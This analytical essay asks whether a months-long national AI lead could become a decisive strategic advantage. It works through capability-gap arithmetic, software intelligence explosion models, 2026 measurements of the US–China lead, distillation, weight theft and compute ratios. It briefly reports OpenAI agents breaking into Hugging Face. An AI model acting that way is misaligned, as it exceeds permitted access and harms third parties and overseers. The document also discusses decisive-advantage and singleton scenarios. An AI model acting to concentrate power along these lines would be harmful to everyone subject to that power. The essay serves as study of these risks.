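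The two sides can also be compared by the total work their AI does. If the rival supplies 80 percent of the world's AI and the leader 20 percent, the rival's systems still do twice as much work in total when the leader's are twice as good. The leader draws level when its systems are four times as good, which is the ratio of the two shares. At ten times, the leader's systems do two and a half times as much work as the rival's, and at a thousand times the rival's do less than half a percent of the combined work. But work does not always add up in this way, because some tasks, such as weapons design, can require one brilliant worker, while others, such as translating for a million offices, require many competent ones.

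In direct contests, such as hacking or air combat, the rival's installed base might lose its value much sooner. A side that is twice as good may win most of the time, and winning could be worth far more than twice as much. But a rival that built a country's telephone network might still have hidden ways into it, which a better AI would have to find and close.

Physical systems and political decisions are the hardest to change. However good the leader's AI is, someone has to build the new data centres, and a government that fears dependence on the leader may ban its products however cheap they are. In such a country, the rival's installed base could survive a thousandfold advantage, and the leader would have to use its power over the government to remove that base.

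### Having the power and using it

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it to form a singleton. Bostrom thought people would be less likely to do so than a superintelligent machine. According to Wu, his reasons included people's uncertainty and the difficulty of coordinating a large group. People also tend to avoid huge gambles, so a government with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not try.

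Patell and Guest define *trampling* as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and they study how the United States could promise not to do it. They stress that nobody knows whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage. If it can, a promise would be hard to believe because the gains from breaking it might exceed any penalty. Today's leaders also cannot bind their successors or be sure how they themselves would behave with so much power.

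A leader that did use its advantage would not have to shut down other countries' AI programmes by force. Amadori and colleagues also describe a deal that Aschenbrenner proposes. Once it was clear that America would win, it would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

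Under a deal like that, Chinese companies might keep many of their foreign customers. Those sales would still bring in money and affect which technical standards other countries used, but they would give China no means of resisting the United States if a later president broke the agreement.

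## How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability

A lead of a few months produces a larger capability gap when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the follower travels the same path as the leader, L months behind, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then L/d doublings ahead, so its systems are 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's. With a four-month lead and a six-month doubling time, the leader's systems are about 1.6 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month and the lead stays at four months, they are 16 times as capable.

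It is hard to say when an AI has become twice as capable. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) counts software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. A smarter AI also counts as a doubling if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. On this measure, a 16-fold gap means the leader gets as much research out of one data centre as the follower gets out of 16 like it.

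Some researchers estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, and guess that automated AI research might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running it, so a company that has finished training one can use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies. Within a few years, the number could be many millions. But the first automated researchers might be slow. If each copy took thousands of times as long as a human expert to do the same work, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

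At today's pace, a four-month lead makes an AI 1.6 times as good, which is too small a gap to make an installed base worthless. The hospital group in the earlier example would probably not switch even to an AI that was twice as good. One that was ten times as good might persuade many such customers, but a leader four months ahead would have that advantage only if capability doubled about every five weeks. To be a thousand times as good, its capability would have to double every 12 days. A 20-month lead would produce a tenfold gap even at today's pace, so the argument doesn't require faster progress if the lead is long enough.

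### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a historical version of this argument in 2019, in reply to people who thought that a slow takeoff spread over many companies and countries could not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world during the industrial era could probably have conquered it. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. If AI makes progress 10 times as fast, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it makes progress 100 times as fast, about four months should be. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

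Paul Christiano objected that a secretive project would lose revenue and also have less technology than its rivals, because companies that trade can use one another's private inventions. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support a project for years, and that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secret one. Another commenter pointed out that a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. If AI companies can do the same, a leader could win customers abroad without giving away its lead.

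In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake none of his critics had caught. He imagines two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Two AI projects behave like this if each relies entirely on its own secret discoveries, and the gap formula then applies with a constant L.

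If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, faster public research speeds up both the leader and the follower. The leader pulls slightly further ahead in capability, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. A follower that lacks 100 of the leader's ideas and acquires 10 new ones a month is ten months behind. If public research becomes ten times as fast, the follower acquires 100 a month and is only one month behind. In the formula, the lead L falls along with the doubling time d. A four-month lead at a six-month doubling time would become a 20-day lead at a one-month doubling time, and the capability gap would still be a factor of 1.6.

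Faster AI progress does not by itself increase the leader's advantage. The extra speed has to come from research that the follower cannot use, which is why the argument depends on automated research inside the leading country's laboratories. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He offers no calculation for the 30 percent figure.

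### When AI does the research

Automated research produces more AI workers, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Eth and Davidson call this a *software intelligence explosion* because it needs no additional chips.

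The letter *r* stands for the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Doubling the software once therefore requires multiplying that total by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AIs are available to do that work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.2, each takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long.

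The value of r also determines how the gap changes. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes a month, as in Eth and Davidson's illustration. Suppose also that the follower automates its research four months after the leader and then repeats the leader's progress, with neither using the other's discoveries.

| r | Each doubling takes | Gap when the follower automates | Gap four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
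| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 7.6 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 | As long as the last | 16 times | 16 times |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 31 times | About 7,600 times |

At r = 0.7, the leader has a large advantage for a few months and then loses most of it, because the follower is making its quick early improvements while the leader struggles with harder ones. The leader would have to use its advantage quickly. At r = 1.2, the gap keeps growing. The last figure in the table isn't literal, since the same arithmetic gives infinite progress about a month later, which physical limits rule out. Eth and Davidson also point out that researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. Accounting for this would make the outcomes for high and low values of r more similar.

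Eth and Davidson's evidence about r comes mostly from Epoch, a research group that compared the efficiency of algorithms with the number of people working on them. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, whose methods are closer to those of today's frontier AI.

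They then raise the estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4 for r, because better ways of using a finished model might up to double it, and new abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and without them the image-recognition range is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion. r must also eventually fall as software approaches the limits set by the hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, models the distance to those limits and the size of the initial speed-up in more detail.

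### Do the experiments need more chips?

Researchers' compute grew almost every year during the period these estimates cover. Extra chips let them run more and larger experiments, so part of the progress that Eth and Davidson credit to research effort may be due to the chips. If so, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

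Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could find mistakes before an experiment started and stop it once the result was clear. They could also work on prompting and other methods that need little compute.

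These replies are weaker if the important discoveries appear only at the largest scale. Eth and Davidson concede that once the frontier has reached a GPT-12, experiments on models the size of GPT-3 may teach researchers little. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and his co-authors found that algorithms had been improving by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If the best algorithms need ever larger computers to be useful, progress will stall soon after the supply of chips stops growing. Another possible explanation for the difference is that researchers who expected to have more compute each year had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without it. An attempt to measure how well extra researchers can replace compute was inconclusive.

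This dispute matters for market share because revenue from customers helps pay for chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although the laboratories still get most of their money from investors. If an intelligence explosion needs much more compute, a country whose companies have customers all over the world could have an advantage in starting one. If it needs only better software, those customers matter much less.

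### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, through the kind of self-improvement that Good had described. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which very little happened until each generation of neutrons produced a slightly larger one, after which the reaction grew by itself. On his view, a small team might go from obscurity to overwhelming superiority before anyone could copy its work.

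Hanson thought that intelligence depends on many tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single team could produce most of them. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, but neither allowed one village or factory to take over. People copied the new methods or traded for their products. Hanson expected that AI might speed up growth as much, and that many firms would share in that growth. He could therefore accept something close to premise 1 and still reject the idea that one project would get far ahead of everyone else.

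In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and within three days it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this supported his view, because a fairly simple method had replaced a great deal of human knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one game is weak evidence about progress across the whole economy. Later language models give each of them some support. A single model can translate, write software and answer legal questions, which suggests that Hanson overestimated how many separate tools would be needed. But several companies in the United States and China built such models by similar methods, much as he would have expected.

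The argument about market share does not require one laboratory to outgrow the whole world, as Yudkowsky claimed it could. The leading country's companies can trade with each other and buy from allies, as Hanson expected firms to do, as long as the country's main rival cannot get the same technology. Christiano also thought that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that it would need less time to do so if progress were faster. Hanson's argument therefore counts against a national lead only if the leader's improvements spread across borders as easily as within its own economy.

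### AI in AI research in 2026

AI companies already use AI for much of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how its staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant to premise 1, because writing more code doesn't necessarily make the next model better.

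In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its research and development. Its own models rated Claude as leading 26 percent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, but that is weak evidence about the effect of full automation. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the speedup could therefore come shortly before the last of the human work is automated.

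OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on. A chart from its report, which Willison (2026) describes, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers want to use these systems, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up research. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who asked that month where the intelligence explosion was, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

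Tests outside the companies have produced modest results so far. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, based one on a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that METR estimated each further one-percent gain would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. The March version was already highly optimised, so few easy improvements may have been left.

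Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI is improving AI strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it occurs when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- *The return to research*, which is r applied to efficiency alone. They use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
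- *The effect of efficiency on capability*. They use 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
- *The effect of capability on research*, which nobody has measured properly.

For the product to exceed 1, the third number must be above about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research roughly 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and spreading that gain over 16 points gives 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4 percent per point.

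On these figures the feedback is too weak, but that result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. More research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough and think the benefit of each additional point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

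The speed of progress would not settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. It is above 1 when each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also be fast while the number was below 1, for example because companies were buying more chips. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median experienced forecaster an 8 percent chance, that the growth rate of *effective compute* would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the quantity of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms.

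An acceleration might also be confined to a few kinds of work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that step, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills that help AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI could become much better at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. A leader's systems might then be 16 times as good as its rival's at designing algorithms but only slightly better at running a hospital. The advantage could still broaden, since a system that is good at designing algorithms could discover a way for AI to learn new work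 from very few examples.

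## How long a lead in AI lasts

For years, the United States has been months ahead of China in AI. Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of its Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Premise 2 requires more than staying ahead, because the country that automates AI research must also stop others from matching its systems until it has used them to gain power.

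### Measuring the American lead

In most estimates, the lead is the time between the release dates of the best Chinese model and an older American model that performs about as well.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison between closed models and open-weight ones, many of the best of which are Chinese. Averaged over each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model was four months behind. This estimate uses a lenient rule for catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's central score to be higher. It would be about seven months if calculated from the average score difference of 8 points and Epoch's finding that the frontier rises by 14 points a year.

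The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, uses a method from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI (2026) converts ability into points, with every additional 200 points tripling the odds of success. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

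The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open and closed models only on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, on which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI found open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The table combines these results with those of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

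| Chinese model | Tests | American model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
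| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

The two-month figure is the least reliable, because DeepSeek chose the tests. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it much harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. On one of the non-public tests, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Both models scored close to full marks on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and their scores differed by no more than three points on any set.

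*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside companies that may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on its own servers.

The lead looks much smaller as a percentage. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were only 3 percent behind in October 2026. DeepSeek's latest model had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, and Anthropic's best 83.4. The Next Web (2026) gives a similar figure, 2.7 percent, from Stanford's AI Index in April. But in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported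 that the best American model scored 65 on another index and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28 percent lower. A percentage depends on how hard the test is, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test rise.

A Chinese model can also be level with the frontier at one kind of work and far behind at another. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of building web pages. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI's model had come out only a week earlier. A week after Kimi K3's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it got to step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step cyberattack, while the best American models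 got to between 28 and 29. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models managed to run their own code through about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 through none. These tests don't directly measure the ability to do AI research, which is the most relevant ability for premise 2.

Testers can compare only the models they can access. Epoch's index leaves out models with too few public results, and companies do not always release their best models. In May 2026, a month after giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, Anthropic released the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to the public. Mythos Preview scored 80 percent in CAISI's program-rewriting test, and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Anyone who looked only at Anthropic's publicly available models would have underestimated its lead. Chinese companies may also have better models than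 the ones they have released. Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep their best models closed, which would make the lag of open models a less reliable measure of how far behind China is.

A reasonable estimate of the American lead in general ability in mid-2026 is six to eight months, which fits Anthropic's estimate of "at least several months". The lead in hacking may have been similar that autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, was six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware says Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, but it gives no method and treats Epoch's hacking result as a measure of general intelligence.

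### What shortens a lead

The cheapest way to catch up is to use ideas that the leader has published or that its former employees bring with them. Kokotajlo found that a lead built mostly on public ideas shrinks when research speeds up, because everyone can use published papers. Former employees also bring unpublished knowledge, such as which expensive experiments failed. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, both returned to China from the United States.

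*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, she writes, and their researchers have fewer chips for testing new ideas. But the number of researchers who leave may be a poor measure of the danger to a lead, since one person who knows how a laboratory trained its best model could help a rival more than fifty who don't.

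Followers also discover methods for themselves, which is easier when they know a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid most of the model's reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1, having probably worked out much of the method on its own. A laboratory that announced it had automated AI research would likewise be telling its rivals that it can be done.

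Stealing a trained model would reduce the leader's advantage to almost nothing on the day of the theft, because the thief would not have to discover anything. A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion of them, according to Epoch's data. At one byte each, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, they would fit on a portable hard drive. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and the leader would go on improving its own. The length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months at today's pace, according to scaling01. By that measure, if the thief could not improve the stolen copy, it would be half as good as the leader's model after about four months, or sooner if AI sped up the research.

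*Distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is slower than theft but needs no break-in. A developer sends a frontier model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this and of getting near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and Tom's Hardware reports that several of China's leading laboratories deny the accusation.

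Distillation has probably become more useful as training has changed. After a model has learned from general text, developers train it further on specialised tasks. Qian cites an estimate that this later stage took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. This stage requires carefully made examples, which are expensive to produce, but a frontier model can supply them cheaply.

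A follower cannot distil abilities that the leader withholds from users. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards that block much of this work, so outsiders could have collected few examples of it. If that is right, followers that rely on distillation will catch up first in ordinary office work and last in the abilities that matter most to armies and spies.

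Finally, a lead can shrink because the leader pauses its own work. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Two weeks is only about 7 percent of a seven-month lead. A pause at one company also does little to reduce the US lead over China if another American company is just as far ahead and keeps working.

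A pause by all the American companies would use up the lead much faster. Qian quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much time as they are ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. She suspects they would always want a larger one. If so, the leader will seldom choose to slow down for safety, and most pauses will follow accidents, as OpenAI's did.

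### What lengthens a lead

Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation, chip smuggling and China's use of American chips in foreign data centres. Its case rests mainly on compute. It cites estimates that Huawei, China's best-known designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and that America will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

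The chips' specifications make the 4 percent plausible. Tom's Hardware lists 2 petaflops (a measure of calculations per second) for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200. If each company made only that chip, Huawei would have to make as many chips as Nvidia to reach 4 percent. Nvidia also sells older, weaker chips, which narrows the average difference per chip, but Huawei has trouble making enough chips.

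Comparing chips by calculation speed exaggerates Huawei's disadvantage for some purposes. Memory often limits how quickly a model can answer its users, and the gap in memory is smaller. The Rubin chip has twice as much memory as Huawei's and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Huawei's chips are therefore less far behind at serving customers than at the heaviest calculations, which matters if China wants to sell AI abroad.

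The 4 percent also does not measure the compute that Chinese laboratories use. It leaves out China's other chipmakers, as well as the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies use. Anthropic itself points to a criminal case about $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China, and to a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

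The 11-fold figure is a forecast that depends on a change of policy. Segal's figures for shares of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 give a ratio of five, which would have to more than double. The Commerce Department has moved in that direction by tightening its rules on renting data centres to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Reuters has reported that Z.ai, the maker of GLM, delayed its releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. The ratio between individual companies can already be larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined.

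As a rough calculation, suppose the effective compute behind the best models grows tenfold a year, through more chips and better algorithms, and both countries know the same methods. If the leader has R times as much compute, the follower is log₁₀ R years behind. A ratio of five gives a lead of about eight months, close to what testers measure now, though that may be a coincidence. A ratio of 11 gives twelve and a half months. A 24-month lead would require 100 times as much compute.

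The bottom of Anthropic's range is therefore believable if the 11-fold forecast is right. The top, 24 months, is harder to reach through chips alone. Even if effective compute grew only fivefold a year, an 11-fold advantage would give an 18-month lead, and the leader would need better methods than its rival to extend it to 24.

Developers keep those methods secret partly by not publishing them and partly by hiding their models' reasoning. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works better with the reasoning than with the answer alone. Tom's Hardware reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the hidden reasoning.

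A company can also prevent distillation by not selling the model at all. Anthropic came close to this with Mythos Preview, but OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5 in the same month. CAISI tested both models with their outer safeguards switched off. GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of CAISI's hacking puzzles, compared with 66 percent for Mythos Preview, and did almost as well at rewriting programs. It was clearly worse at turning software flaws into working attacks, scoring 41 percent to Mythos Preview's 57. So Chinese laboratories could not query Mythos Preview, but they could query a model that was about as good for many purposes. Holding back one company's best model helps the national lead only if its competitors do not sell a similar one.

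### Selling a model or keeping it

Releasing a model to the public brings in revenue and customers, but it may also let a rival distil the model, which means training its own model on the released model's outputs. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January. A Chinese rival would need nine months to build an equally good one through its own research, but only five if it could distil the American model. If the laboratory sells the model immediately, the rival catches up in June. If it waits until May, the rival catches up in October. Waiting beyond May wouldn't extend the lead, because the rival would catch up in October through its own research anyway, and the laboratory would lose revenue every extra month.

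In practice the laboratory would not know either number. It might wait eight months to protect a lead that lasts only six.

If an American company held back its best model, it would have to compete with an older one against rivals that are nearly as good and much cheaper. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). AISI found that one full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheaper models did not get further. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue of more than $65 billion a year.

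The conflict between spreading a model widely and keeping its technology from rivals is sharper for the leader than for a follower. When Moonshot publishes its weights, it gives up control of the model and some income, but American laboratories learn little from a model that is behind their own. If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos, China would gain in a day what might otherwise take it many months to develop. A country that is behind can therefore give its models away to gain market share, while the leading country has to charge for its models, restrict them or risk its lead.

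Anthropic wants both the lead in AI and the customers. It asks the US government to promote American AI abroad, to confirm in law that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, and to help companies share information about them. This could work if companies can tell distillers from customers, but a distiller that spreads its questions over thousands of accounts may look like thousands of ordinary customers. Stricter identity checks would catch more distillers but also turn away some honest buyers. That would probably happen most often in countries where the company has little business yet, which are the markets the American export programme is supposed to win.

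Selling chips or cloud capacity to friendly countries avoids this problem, since a customer that runs its own software on American hardware learns nothing about the seller's best model. A country could win market share in infrastructure while keeping its frontier models at home, but it would still be selling chips that its own laboratories might want.

### Today's lead and a lead during takeoff

The measured lead may not hold in the future. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched an American model from six months earlier, but Chinese models could take longer than six months to match the best American models of June if American progress had sped up or Chinese laboratories were running short of chips. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Three months after GPT-5.5 came out, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent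 on the test of turning flaws into attacks, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5.

The lead is also short today because American companies sell their best models, or something close to them, within months. A company with automated researchers would have a strong reason to keep them for its own use, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. That would stop rivals from distilling them. The company's staff would also be less useful to a rival if AI systems made most of the discoveries and few people understood them. With 11 times as many chips, the leader could run about 11 times as many automated researchers as a rival with equally good software. These factors could make a lead during takeoff longer than any that testers have measured since 2023.

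Other changes would shorten the lead. The weights of an automated researcher would be far more valuable than those of a chatbot, so a rival would try harder to steal them or to sabotage the work. And if both countries still knew the same methods, faster progress would shorten the lead as measured in months. In the calculation above, having 11 times as much effective compute gives a lead of twelve and a half months when effective compute grows tenfold a year, but about six months when it grows a hundredfold. The follower would match any given system sooner, although the leader would still have 11 times as much effective compute.

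For these reasons, the seven-month average is a poor forecast of how long a lead would last during takeoff. It is more useful as an estimate of the lead when takeoff begins, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so the starting lead would depend heavily on timing. The American lead would be smaller if takeoff began just after a Chinese breakthrough than if it began just before.

No country is known to have kept a major AI capability to itself for years since 2023, but none has yet seriously tried. Premise 2 is most believable for a leader that makes its main discoveries in secret, prevents theft and keeps its best systems off the market. Such a leader would give up customers when it most needed money for chips, so it would need investors or its government to pay instead.

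## From capability to economic dominance

For the economic half of premise 3 to hold, a country with the best AI in the world would have to turn it into wealth before its rivals caught up. In the boldest version of this claim, a country with enough AI labour would grow its economy larger than all the others combined. It would then own most of the world's factories and earn most of the world's income without conquering anyone. Whose chips and models other countries had bought beforehand would hardly matter.

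### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought expects growth to get faster and faster once AI and robots can do both the thinking and the physical work. Today output depends on workers, and no country can manufacture workers. With AI and robots, a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

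In his simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. If output starts at Y₀, then after t years it is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where k is a constant. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40 and initially grow by 3 and 2 percent a year. After 30 years their outputs are 600 and 100. Three years later they are 6,000 and about 118, so the larger country produces 98 percent of the total. The formula gives infinite output soon after that, so it can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth.

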